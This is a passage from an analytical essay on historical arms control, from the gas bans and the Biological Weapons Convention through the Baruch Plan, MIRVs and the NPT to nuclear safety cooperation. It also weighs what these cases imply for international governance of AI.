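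French troops threw tear gas grenades in August 1914, with no effect. Germany fired 3,000 shells containing an irritant that October and 18,000 tear gas shells the following January, and those failed too. On 22 April 1915, at Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters by hand and released 170 tons of chlorine, which killed or injured about 6,000 French troops. Papers Past's *Asphyxiating Gases* records that six days later the British war minister, Lord Kitchener, reminded the House of Lords that Germany had signed the declaration. Germany replied that the declaration covered only projectiles. Britain also used canisters within months. Soon both sides were firing gas shells without any legal excuse, and they had fired 66 million by the end of the war.

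The declaration did not reassure either side about the other. Germany knew of the French experiments and feared that France would use gas first. American newspapers had also described a French shell that released poison gas. The story was false, but CNAS suggests it may have helped push Germany into developing its own. The two sides had no agreed way to find out what the other was making.

In the Second World War all the major powers had poison gas, yet they barely used it on the battlefield. By then they knew, as they had not in 1915, that it would not win the war and that the enemy would retaliate with gas. This complicates the argument that states should agree to a ban while a technology's value is still uncertain. Uncertainty may make a ban easier to sign, but it also makes the weapon more tempting to a state desperate to break a stalemate.

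The ban on dropping explosives from balloons did not hold either. When states renewed it in 1907, airships were flying, and Germany and France, which had both signed in 1899, did not sign again. They had given up bombing from the air while it was impractical and took back the option when it began to look useful. Germany did accept a separate rule in 1907 against bombarding undefended towns by any means. A German airship nevertheless bombed Liège in the first month of the First World War, killing nine civilians, and German air raids on Britain later killed about 1,400 people. The rule was also weak because a few guns were enough to make a city legally "defended", even though air defences were too weak to keep any city safe. Germany justified bombing Warsaw in 1939 by arguing that the city was defended.

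### Antarctica, orbit and the seabed

The early bans of the Cold War lasted longer. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 kept military bases, manoeuvres and weapons off a continent where Britain, Argentina and Chile claimed overlapping territory. It has the strongest checks of the eight, since the main parties may send observers to any station at any time. Governments accepted inspection easily because the stations contained little that anyone wanted to hide.

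The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibits states from putting nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit, and from placing any weapons on the moon. States may visit one another's facilities on the moon, but nobody has a right to inspect a satellite before launch. The Soviet Union first tried to tie the treaty to limits on short- and medium-range missiles but later dropped the demand.

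In the same year, the Soviet Union deployed a weapon that came very close to violating the treaty. Its fractional orbital bombardment system would have sent a nuclear warhead over Antarctica to reach the United States from the south, while American early-warning radars faced north. The warhead would have come down before completing an orbit. The US government decided that this did not breach the treaty, partly because the tests had carried no nuclear weapons. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026), Russia has since revived the idea and tested a system in May 2026.

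A more direct challenge became public in February 2024, when the White House said that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon. The Arms Control Association reported that White House spokesman John Kirby said Russia had not deployed the weapon but that it would violate the treaty. Russia denied the claim, according to the Polish Institute of International Affairs report *Russia Working on New Space-Based Anti-Satellite Capabilities*. A nuclear explosion in low orbit could destroy or disable large numbers of satellites.

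American officials have linked the project to Cosmos 2553, a satellite that Russia launched a few weeks before it invaded Ukraine in 2022. According to the German research institute SWP (2025), analysts generally agree that the satellite is not itself a working weapon, although some American media have reported that it carries a dummy warhead. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that tracking companies have seen it spinning, which suggests that it may no longer work.

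The treaty bans putting such a weapon in orbit but not designing or building one on the ground. In April 2024 the United States and Japan, with 65 co-sponsors, proposed a UN Security Council resolution that also called on states not to develop one, according to the Secure World Foundation, a space security organisation. Russia vetoed it, objecting that it focused too narrowly on nuclear arms, according to Particle News' *Russian Satellite Allegedly Linked to Nuclear ASAT Program Shows Erratic Behavior*.

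In 1967, a bomb in orbit was a clumsy way to hit a city that a missile could reach from the ground. Today the target would be satellites, because armed forces depend on them. FPRI's *Russian Thinking About Anti-Satellite Warfare* (2026) argues that Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence system with interceptors in space, gives Russian planners a further reason to bypass the treaty. If the American account is right, the ban lasted more than fifty years but did not end Russia's interest in the weapon.

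The Seabed Treaty of 1971 has a similar history. The Soviet Union wanted to ban all military equipment from the ocean floor and open every installation to inspection. The United States refused, because it needed its underwater sensors to detect submarines and did not want Soviet inspectors at its non-nuclear sites. It also argued that a nuclear installation would be too large to hide. The two sides agreed to ban weapons of mass destruction beyond a 12-mile coastal zone, and each party would check compliance through its own observation. Neither gave up much, because submarines could already carry missiles under the sea and, unlike a fixed launcher, could move.

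In May 2026 the German broadcasters WDR and NDR reported that Russia was working on missiles that could be launched from the seabed. Their findings draw on satellite images, Russian scientific databases and interviews with military officers, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s secret “Skythen” project would station nuclear missiles on seabed*. NV's *Russia may place nuclear missiles on seafloor* reports that Western intelligence officials suspect the missiles are meant for the Arctic Ocean. Seabed capsules for the missiles would let Russia spend less on submarines, and the idea resembles an old American programme, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia may revive Cold War-era underwater missile program* (2026).

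The treaty allows a state to put such weapons on the seabed close to its own coast, so these reports do not show that Russia has broken it. NATO noticed the project partly by watching the movements of a specialised ship, an example of the treaty's method of checking compliance.

### Weather and lasers

The Environmental Modification Convention of 1977 prohibits hostile use of techniques with "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects" on the environment. The United States had already tried a crude version of such a technique, seeding clouds over Southeast Asia from 1967 to 1972 to prolong the rains and turn enemy supply routes to mud. The US government renounced such methods in 1972, and the Senate called for a treaty. Cloud seeding was unreliable, and it is debatable whether its effects would have been severe enough to fall under the ban. But the United States did give up a method its own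 forces had been using, and no state is known to have built an environmental weapon since.

The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers came later in the technology's development. The US Army had been developing a rifle-mounted laser, and a Chinese company was marketing a portable one. The Pentagon cancelled the American project that year. CNAS judges that blinding lasers would have military value and that many armed forces could make them.

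The protocol covers only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, and CNAS thinks this narrow scope is part of the reason for its success. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs or dazzle an enemy temporarily, so they kept most of the military benefit. Compliance would be hard to check because the rule depends on what the designers intended, not on how powerful the laser is. A state could cheat by describing a blinding weapon as a powerful dazzler.

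### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the clearest case of a signed promise that gave false reassurance. Its parties agreed not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but could still work with dangerous microbes for peaceful purposes such as making vaccines. The ban was early only in the sense that no major power yet depended on the weapons, though the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all run programmes.

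When Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968, it said verification was not technically possible. The equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and a small building can hold enough to be dangerous. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced American biological weapons without asking for anything in return, and the United States then destroyed its stocks. His administration considered the weapons militarily useless, so it had little reason to insist on inspections.

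The convention therefore has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union could veto any action there.

The Soviet Union was building a new generation of biological weapons when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which passed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The programme worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, employed tens of thousands of people at its height, and continued into the 1990s.

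In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed more than 60 people who lived or worked downwind. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The US government voiced suspicions in 1980, but it had no right to send inspectors, and several respected American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. Western governments learned the extent of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

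For those 17 years the convention produced almost no evidence about Soviet intentions. The Soviet Union signed, denied any wrongdoing and reported no weapons, as it would have done if it had been complying. The lack of a proven breach was therefore little reason to trust it more as the years passed.

The trust was misplaced, but the United States had not needed much of it to sign. The Nixon administration believed that a Soviet violation would bring the Soviet Union little advantage. In terms of the previous section's model, it expected little harm from being betrayed, so a low estimate of Soviet honesty was enough. Its mistake was partly about the weapons' potential. By the 1980s Soviet scientists were using genetic engineering to make germs that could resist antibiotics, which was barely possible when Nixon's advisers judged the weapons useless.

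The Soviets also distrusted the Americans. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who emigrated to the United States in 1992, recalled that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement and assumed that the American programme had gone further underground. Destroying an arsenal and closing laboratories ought to be a good costly signal, but it works only if the other side can see that it happened. The United States had really disarmed, but the Soviet Union had no agreed way to confirm it.

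States spent much of the 1990s negotiating an inspection system for the convention, partly because the Soviet programme had been discovered. In 2001 the US government rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch determined cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. Inspections have had more success with chemical weapons. By 2022 inspectors had verified the destruction of 99% of the stockpiles that parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention had declared. That figure excludes any undeclared stockpiles, and Syria used chemical weapons after joining.

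### What counts as success

CNAS lists the Biological Weapons Convention as "generally successful, with some exceptions". This is generous, since one of the treaty's main sponsors violated it on an enormous scale from the start, but it makes more sense given how the survey defines success. CNAS counts arms control as successful when states restrain what they develop, produce, deploy or use, and treats success as a matter of degree. Most states have not pursued biological weapons, and no major power has used them in war since 1972.

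The survey's 44 entries range from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows, through the medieval popes' bans on the crossbow, to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. The bans it rates as successful cover weapons in Antarctica, in orbit and on the seabed, environmental warfare, and blinding lasers. It rates the 1899 ban on gas as a failure and the ban on balloon-dropped explosives as short-lived. The ratings date from 2022, before the American allegations about a Russian nuclear weapon in space and the reports of missiles on the seabed.

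CNAS explains these results by how desirable and how feasible each restraint was. Desirability depends on how horrible or destabilising a weapon seems, weighed against its military value. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether armed forces can obey it in practice, whether others can check that they do, and how many states have to agree. Few states had to agree to the bans on weapons in orbit and on the seabed, because only the United States and the Soviet Union could have deployed such weapons in any number.

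Clear rules were also easier to keep than complicated ones. The ban on gas left little room for dispute in the Second World War. Britain and Germany also tried at first to avoid bombing each other's civilians, but that meant distinguishing military targets from the cities around them. In August 1940 German crews lost their way at night and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in response, and within weeks the two sides had abandoned their restraint. An early ban that depends on fine distinctions could collapse in the same way, even if nobody means to break it.

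CNAS draws on two legal scholars, Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who each studied what makes weapons easy or hard to regulate. Both put a weapon's effectiveness first. Watts also found that efforts to regulate new weapons have a mixed record, but that weapons become harder to control after armed forces have built them into their operations. Acting early therefore seems to help mainly by avoiding that later difficulty, and it does not make up for a weapon being very useful.

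### Did the bans cause the restraint?

The good record of early bans may be due more to which weapons states choose to ban than to the bans themselves. Suppose states consider banning ten new weapons. They would never have built seven of them and badly want the other three, so they ban only the seven. All seven bans then hold, even though none of them changed what states built.

A list of bans that held leaves out the bans that states refused. Russia proposed a ban on submarines at The Hague in 1899, and the other delegates voted it down. Few of them thought submarines would be useful for more than defending a coast, but smaller navies wanted to keep a cheap weapon. Within twenty years, submarines had sunk a great many merchant ships. Such a list also leaves out the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy and the failure to stop missiles with multiple warheads, where states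 had more to gain from the weapons.

States have also held back from weapons that no treaty banned. The United States and the Soviet Union both cancelled anti-satellite programmes in the 1980s, and no country has openly built large numbers of neutron bombs, which kill people with radiation while doing less damage to buildings. If weapons can go undeployed for decades without a ban, then the fact that a banned weapon was not deployed is weak evidence that the ban was responsible.

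CNAS accepts that most successful bans cover weapons that are not especially effective, but it argues that states sometimes give up useful ones too. Most armies have renounced gas, even though it forces enemy troops to fight in masks, which make it hard to breathe, see and aim. Armies have also largely kept to the 1899 ban on using expanding bullets in war, although police forces prefer these bullets because they stop an attacker more reliably and are less likely to pass through and hit someone else. Both weapons were already available when the lasting restraint took hold, so these examples show that bans on useful weapons can work, but not that bans agreed before deployment do.

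A better defence of early bans is that they can stop people from acquiring a stake in a weapon. A weapon that no one is allowed to develop has no budget, no factory and no officers whose careers depend on it, so years later nobody in the defence ministry is asking for it. On this view, a ban may matter even if states did not want the weapon when they agreed to it, because the ban may be part of the reason they still don't. However, a ban that prevented all interest in a weapon would look exactly like a ban on a useless one.

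To judge whether a ban restrained states, we need cases in which a state had some reason to want the weapon. Antarctica provides modest evidence that bans can work. Britain and Argentina fought a war over the Falkland Islands in 1982 while claiming much of the same Antarctic territory, and neither carried the fighting there, but Antarctica offered little military advantage to either of them. Blinding lasers are probably the best evidence, because armies could build them, saw some use for them and had projects under way. The United States cancelled its project in the year of the protocol, perhaps because the ban stopped a constituency for the weapon from growing, or more simply because dazzlers, which impair sight only temporarily, were good enough.

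The early bans did poorly when a state came to want the weapon badly. Germany got around the wording of the ban on gas in less than sixteen years, and the Soviet Union ignored the convention on biological weapons from the day it signed. The ban on orbital weapons had some effect on the design of the Soviet orbital system, whose designers kept the warhead from completing an orbit, although the weapon could still reach its target.

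The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit now offers an unusually good test, because Russia appears to want such a weapon and to be able to build it. If Russia finishes the weapon but leaves it on the ground for years, that will be stronger evidence that the treaty caused restraint than there was when no state was interested. Even then, Russia might have held back because a nuclear explosion in orbit would also destroy Russian and Chinese satellites.

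## Why did early control of nuclear weapons fail?

Only one country had nuclear weapons before August 1949, and only five had tested one by 1968, so governments had several chances to agree on limits early. They failed to put the bomb under international control in the 1940s. In 1968 they agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which almost every state has since joined, but around 1970 they failed to ban missiles that carry several warheads.

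### The proposal to tell Stalin

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted talks on controlling atomic energy to begin before the bomb existed. In 1944 he met the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, and then President Franklin Roosevelt. He urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the American bomb programme and to open talks, because he expected an arms race otherwise. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, recount that Bohr left Roosevelt believing he had made a good impression, but Roosevelt mainly saw him as a possible security risk.

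Two American science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, gave similar advice that September. They expected the American and British lead to last three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. They proposed sharing the science with every country, keeping manufacturing and military details secret, and relying on international inspectors to find hidden work. Roosevelt's successor, Harry Truman, met Stalin at Potsdam in July 1945 but avoided telling him clearly what the United States had built. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

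Soviet spies were already reporting on the American programme, so Stalin would have learned little from an American announcement. It might still have been evidence of good faith, because he could have checked it against his agents' reports, but nobody knows how he would have responded.

### From Acheson and Lilienthal to Baruch

The Department of Energy reports that in polls from September 1945, about 70% of the public and over 90% of the congressmen questioned objected to sharing atomic secrets with other nations. Vannevar Bush nevertheless proposed a plan in November that would begin with an exchange of basic science, move on to inspections, and end with the United States converting its bombs to peaceful uses. This was an early version of the idea that sharing knowledge can help countries agree on limits later. Stalin, however, saw scientific exchange mainly as a way to extract secrets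 from the Americans.

In December 1945 the Soviet government agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. It insisted that the commission answer to the Security Council on security matters, because the Soviet Union had a veto there.

The most detailed American plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal report, followed in March 1946. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired the committee responsible for it, and David Lilienthal led the consultants who wrote it, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. They believed that inspection alone would fail because a plant that makes fuel for power stations can also help to make bombs, so inspectors would have to judge what its owners intended. The report proposed an international authority that would own all uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. A country with its own uranium mine or dangerous plant would then be in violation,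 whatever the purpose.

The authority would spread its plants across several countries. If the arrangement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their territory, no country would have them all. The report left out punishments to avoid suggesting distrust of the Soviet Union.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American position. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" and rewrote the plan. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* says his one major change was to add penalties, but Zaidi and Dafoe count several major changes. Baruch presented the revised plan on 14 June 1946, and the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later.

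| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mining and refining | An international authority owns and runs it | Private companies may run it under licence or inspection | No international ownership |
| What comes first | States set up the authority and begin to disclose their facilities | A survey of Soviet resources | States outlaw the bomb |
| American bombs | The United States gives them up in the last stage | The United States gives them up in the last stage | The United States destroys them within three months |
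| Punishment | Not specified | Swift penalties that no state can veto | Each state punishes violators under its own laws; the veto remains |

For six months neither side changed its position. On 30 December 1946 the commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still needed the approval of the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it, and it had effectively failed by early 1947. The American arsenal grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949. During the war, people in Washington had joked about the Russians' lack of technical skill. When the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, most American planners were surprised.

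### Which explanations do the documents support?

Zaidi and Dafoe regard the failure as overdetermined, meaning it had more causes than were needed to produce it. The evidence for some of these causes is much better than for others.

The dispute over the veto received the most attention at the time but probably mattered least. If a state had broken the agreement by building bombs, the others could have gone to war with or without the Security Council's permission. Acheson and the commentator Walter Lippmann both criticized Baruch's position on these grounds. *Memorandum by Mr. James E. Doyle* advised Acheson in late June that it was unwise to raise enforcement yet, but Baruch had already done so in public and had left himself little room to retreat. The Soviet Union had reason to value its veto, because most members of the United Nations sided with the United States, but it justified its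 abstention in December on the grounds that the plan did not prohibit the bomb.

The order of inspection and disarmament was a more serious obstacle. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would reveal its uranium deposits and laboratories while the United States went on making bombs. If the Americans then withdrew, they would keep their arsenal and a list of targets. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, compared this to a card game in which the Soviet Union had to show its only two cards before the United States decided whether to go on playing. Gromyko's plan put the risk on the United States, which would destroy its bombs first and discuss later how to check that nobody else was building any.

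The American and Soviet plans each required the other side to risk betrayal first. Better drafting could not have removed this problem, because inspections thorough enough to find a secret Soviet bomb programme would also have shown the Americans where to attack it.

Another explanation, best supported by the Soviet archives, is that Stalin had already decided to build a bomb. He had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables in which Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, worked on the Soviet position in late 1946. In November they added a call for permanent international inspection. A Soviet scientific adviser had warned Molotov a few weeks earlier that their position was weak because they seemed to oppose inspection altogether, so the call may have been an attempt to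 fix that weakness rather than a real concession.

Sobolev, a Soviet diplomat, privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its own policies without outside interference or control. Forty years later, Gromyko wrote that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his either.

The second half of Gromyko's remark supports the explanation based on the American monopoly. The United States was sending its soldiers home and saw the bomb as its main protection against the Soviet army in Europe. Many American officials also expected to stay ahead for years. By mid-1946 the Truman administration had lost whatever hope it had of an agreement and, like the Soviet government, was negotiating for propaganda. Molotov denounced the plan that October as a device for preserving the American monopoly. He had an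 interest in saying so, but the order of the plan's steps supports his claim.

The effects of espionage and general hostility are harder to assess. The discovery of Soviet spying made Americans more suspicious, but historians disagree about how much it changed policy. Quarrels over Poland, Germany and Iran reduced trust on both sides, made the bomb seem more necessary, and might have prevented agreement even on a fairer plan.

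The best supported explanations for the failure are that Stalin was determined to build a bomb and that the United States was reluctant to give up its own before the Soviet Union had opened itself to inspection. Most of the evidence concerns the period after Hiroshima, and historians know much more about American decisions than Soviet ones, so it is unclear whether Bohr's approach could have worked in 1944. The two governments also started with a plan to control the most powerful weapon in the world, without a record of smaller agreements from which each could judge the other.

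### Missiles with several warheads

The United States and the Soviet Union later had another chance to stop a weapon early, with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send several warheads to different targets. The United States began flight tests in August 1968 and deployed the first such missiles in June 1970. The Soviet Union was several years behind.

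MIRVs made it more attractive to strike first. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles with one warhead apiece. An attacker has to use at least one missile for every missile it destroys, so it gains nothing. If each missile carries three warheads, the attacker can aim at all 1,000 enemy missiles with 334 of its own and still have 666 left. Each country then has reason to fire early in a crisis, before it loses its own missiles.

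A ban would have been fairly easy to check before testing was complete. Commanders will not rely on a new missile until it has flown many times, and each country could watch the other's long-range tests with radar and ships, so a test ban would have needed no inspectors. After the tests, a ban on deployment would have been harder to check because satellites could not count the warheads under a missile's nose cone. Inspectors would have had to look inside the missiles, and the Soviet Union refused to admit them.

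In April 1970, during the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the United States and the Soviet Union each proposed a ban on missiles carrying multiple independently targeted warheads (MIRVs). The American proposal prohibited testing and deployment but required inspections on Soviet territory. The Soviet proposal prohibited production and deployment but allowed testing. The United States had already done much of its testing, so its proposal would have preserved its lead. The Soviet proposal would have let the Soviet Union catch up while making it very hard to verify that production had stopped. As in the 1946 negotiations over atomic weapons, each side offered terms that left the other with most of the risk.

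The SALT accords of May 1972 restricted missile defences and froze the number of missile launchers, but they did not limit how many warheads a missile could carry. *The Baruch Plan*, a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee study published the same year, looked to a second round of talks to go further. The Soviet Union tested its own multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs) in 1973 and soon deployed them. In 1974 Henry Kissinger, who had been Nixon's national security adviser during the talks, said he wished he had thought harder about what a world with MIRVs would be like.

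American and Russian inspectors eventually counted warheads on each other's missiles, after a 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union took effect in December 1994. By then relations had improved greatly, but each side had thousands of warheads on such missiles. Around 1970, when the two governments were still hostile, they missed a chance to stop the weapon with methods both already accepted.

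### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in July 1968, a few weeks before the first MIRV test. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had already tested nuclear weapons, so the treaty came late for them, but it came early for most other countries.

The treaty is a bargain between these two groups. The five nuclear states promise not to help others acquire the bomb and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other states promise not to acquire it and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they keep the right to civilian nuclear technology. They also gain some assurance that their neighbours are not acquiring the bomb, which matters to a country that would want one only if its neighbour had one.

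The NPT avoided the problem that defeated the Baruch Plan because it did not require either superpower to disarm first. It mostly restricted countries that did not yet have nuclear weapons. Benjamin Boudreaux, whose work Hatz (2025) discusses in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, argues that the treaty became possible only when the United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other and shared an interest in keeping the bomb from everyone else.

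Inspections helped other states judge whether a non-nuclear state was keeping its promise after it had signed. IAEA inspectors measure nuclear material, seal containers, install cameras and compare what they find with the state's records. A government that moves plutonium out of a civilian plant risks discovery before it can finish a weapon. An honest government can show each year that no material is missing, while members of the Biological Weapons Convention have no agreed way to show that they are complying.

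At first, IAEA inspectors worked mainly at sites that governments had declared. Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty but ran a secret weapons programme alongside its inspected facilities, and the IAEA learned its extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. In 1997 the agency introduced an additional agreement that lets inspectors visit more places and take environmental samples. In North Korea, inspectors found in 1992 that the government's account of its plutonium did not match their measurements. This warned other states, but none stopped North Korea from leaving the treaty and then testing a bomb in 2006. After South Africa dismantled the six bombs it had built and joined the treaty in 1991, the IAEA could examine its records and facilities to confirm that the weapons were gone.

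President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. According to *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), only ten have ever acquired them, including South Africa. The NPT was not the only reason. American protection made the bomb less necessary for countries such as West Germany and Japan, and many other countries never wanted it. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed outside the treaty and built weapons. Still, the NPT is better evidence for early agreement than most of the bans in the previous section, because dozens of countries could have built a bomb and some had begun to try.

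### Does the comparison help with AI?

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many of the ways they use this history do not require AI to closely resemble nuclear technology. A policy that worked for uranium but would fail for software can show what AI agreements need to do differently. The history also makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because the American government once offered, at least on paper, to give up its monopoly on the bomb.

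Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, drew lessons for military AI from nuclear arms control in a 2019 article. He emphasised the norms that made nuclear weapons shameful to acquire and the networks of experts who helped governments design limits. *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) builds on both points and revives a Cold War idea called graduated reciprocation, in which one power takes a cautious step on its own and keeps urging the others to match it. McNamara suggests that the European Union might go first because it cares less about military advantage in AI than the United States or China does. Rivals would have to be able to see that the step was real, which was also the difficulty with Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons.

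Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a British research institute, rejected the nuclear model for AI in 2023. McNamara cites their objection that there is little hard scientific evidence that AI threatens human existence, and that nuclear parallels distract from more realistic problems, such as failures in AI that runs national infrastructure. Other critics point out that AI is useful throughout the economy, that private companies develop most of it, and that software is easy to copy. AI has also had no equivalent of Hiroshima to persuade governments that they face the same danger.

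These objections are strong reasons not to copy a nuclear institution. An IAEA inspector can weigh plutonium to check whether any is missing, but a thief can copy an AI model and leave the original in place. The objections are weaker reasons to dismiss the lesson of 1946, because two governments that wanted to limit AI would still have to decide whether the country that is ahead stops before the country that is behind opens its laboratories, and each would still prefer the other to go first.

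The MIRV case applies less well to AI. MIRVs would have been easy to ban for a time because missile tests were visible from a distance, whereas a developer can train and test an AI model inside a building. Large training runs do need many specialised chips, which governments can try to track, so some researchers propose controlling chips much as the nuclear regime controls uranium. Unlike uranium, however, chips emit no radiation for detectors to find. Vermeer thinks a nuclear-style system could suit AI if it threatens broad harm, requires substantial resources and depends on physical equipment that outsiders can monitor. If dangerous AI becomes cheap to build, the last two conditions will no longer hold.

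Nuclear weapons and AI may differ even more in their military value. Once a country can survive a nuclear attack and retaliate, more bombs add little to its security. The superpowers were close to that position when they agreed to the NPT, so they could cooperate against the spread of the bomb without settling their own rivalry. Zaidi and Dafoe see no comparable plateau in AI. If every improvement continues to bring a military advantage, the leading countries may never care more about stopping others than about overtaking each other.

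## Did sharing nuclear safety knowledge build trust?

While the American and Soviet governments were failing to limit their arsenals, each had reason to want the other's weapons under firm control. A missile fired by a rogue Soviet officer would have killed as many Americans as one fired on Moscow's orders. They could therefore cooperate on safety without giving up any weapons.

### Locks on warheads

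A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that stops a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters a code. The crew has the weapon, but a higher authority has the code and sends it only with an order to fire. Early PALs were little more than combination locks. In later designs, the lock sits deep inside the warhead and disables the weapon after several wrong attempts. One weapons designer described such a lock as very hard to bypass.

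The United States wanted the locks mainly for its weapons in Europe, many of which were on allied bases with few American guards. In the Executive Office of the President's *NSA, Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO Memorandum No. 160* (1962), President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, sets out a crash programme to fit them there. Progress elsewhere was slow, and in 1974 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, found that some tactical weapons still had no locks.

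By then the United States had long since told the Soviet Union about the locks. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Defense Department's general counsel, John McNaughton, described them in a public speech at the University of Michigan. He explained their purpose but not how to build them. American officials hoped that Moscow would copy the idea, and the Soviet Union later fitted coded locks of its own, though it is unclear how much the speech influenced this. Sharing the idea also revealed little about American intentions, because a government planning a surprise attack would have been just as happy for its enemy's weapons to be locked.

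In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares four cases to examine why the United States has helped some countries secure their weapons more than others.

| Country | What the United States shared | What helped or got in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, early 1960s | The idea of the lock, in public | The idea was simple and gave away no warhead designs |
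| China, 1990s | Nothing on locks, despite a Chinese request | Officials feared revealing how American warheads work |
| Pakistan, around 2001 | Training, fences and detection equipment, but no locks | American legal limits, and Pakistani fears of a hidden off switch |
| Russia, from 1994 | Methods for keeping warheads safe and secure | Weapons scientists on both sides already knew one another |

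Ding's explanation centres on the technology's complexity. A government can share a simple safety idea in a speech, even with an enemy it does not trust. But a modern lock is part of the warhead, so engineers who help to fit one have to discuss how the warhead works, and much of what they know is not written down. The helper worries about giving away its designs, and the recipient worries about spying or sabotage. Ding argues that experts can get past these worries only if they have already built trust by working together.

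The argument is plausible, but four cases are too few to tell whether complexity or politics explains the outcomes. Russia in the 1990s was friendly and poor and had a lot of poorly guarded plutonium, while Pakistan had tested its first bombs only in 1998. American help to France, an ally, also shows that governments can limit what they reveal. From the early 1970s, American scientists secretly advised French weapons designers, partly by listening to their ideas and telling them which were wrong.

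### Measuring each other's bombs

The American and Russian weapons laboratories first worked together because of a dispute over a treaty. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in July 1974, limits underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Neither government had ratified it. Both said they were observing it, but each accused the other of cheating. About 160 such claims were on file in Geneva, according to *Side-by-Side as Equals* (1996), a discussion among American participants published in Los Alamos Science.

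The accusations came largely from a measurement problem, which *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) explains. Each side estimated the yield of the other's tests from seismic waves recorded far away. The basic formula is M = A + B log q + correction, where M is the strength of the wave and q is the yield in kilotons. A and B come from past tests of known yield, and the correction allows for differences in the rock.

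The American formula relied largely on tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves. The rock beneath the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan weakens them less, so the same bomb seems larger when measured from a distance. The United States had seen in 1965 how large this error could be, when the Nevada formula gave an estimate of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska. It nevertheless adopted a correction only about half as large as the data suggested. From 1981 until 1990, it repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

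The treaty's remedy was for the two sides to exchange the yields of past tests from each testing area, which would have shown how large the correction should be. But the exchange was to happen only after ratification, which the Senate put off partly because some senators doubted the measurements. As a result, data that might have eased those doubts was not exchanged until June 1988.

President Ronald Reagan wanted to measure the yield of Soviet nuclear tests at the test site with a method called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up. Engineers calculate the yield from how fast the cable shortens and the properties of the rock. The Soviet negotiators preferred seismic methods. Don Eilers, a Los Alamos scientist on the American delegation, recalled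 that for a year and a half the two sides did little but look at each other across a table.

They broke the deadlock by agreeing to try out the methods together, in what they called the Joint Verification Experiment:

1. In December 1987 the two governments agreed to measure one nuclear test at each other's site.
2. In January 1988 twenty Americans visited Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, becoming the first Americans to set foot on a Soviet test site. Soviet specialists visited Nevada later that month.
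3. In May the foreign ministers signed a detailed agreement in Moscow.
4. In July, in Nevada, the two teams compared their measurements of how shock waves move through the local rock. They had feared a mismatch, but the results agreed closely.
5. On 17 August the United States exploded a bomb in Nevada, and both teams measured it with their own equipment.
6. On 14 September the Soviet Union exploded one at Semipalatinsk, and both teams measured that too.

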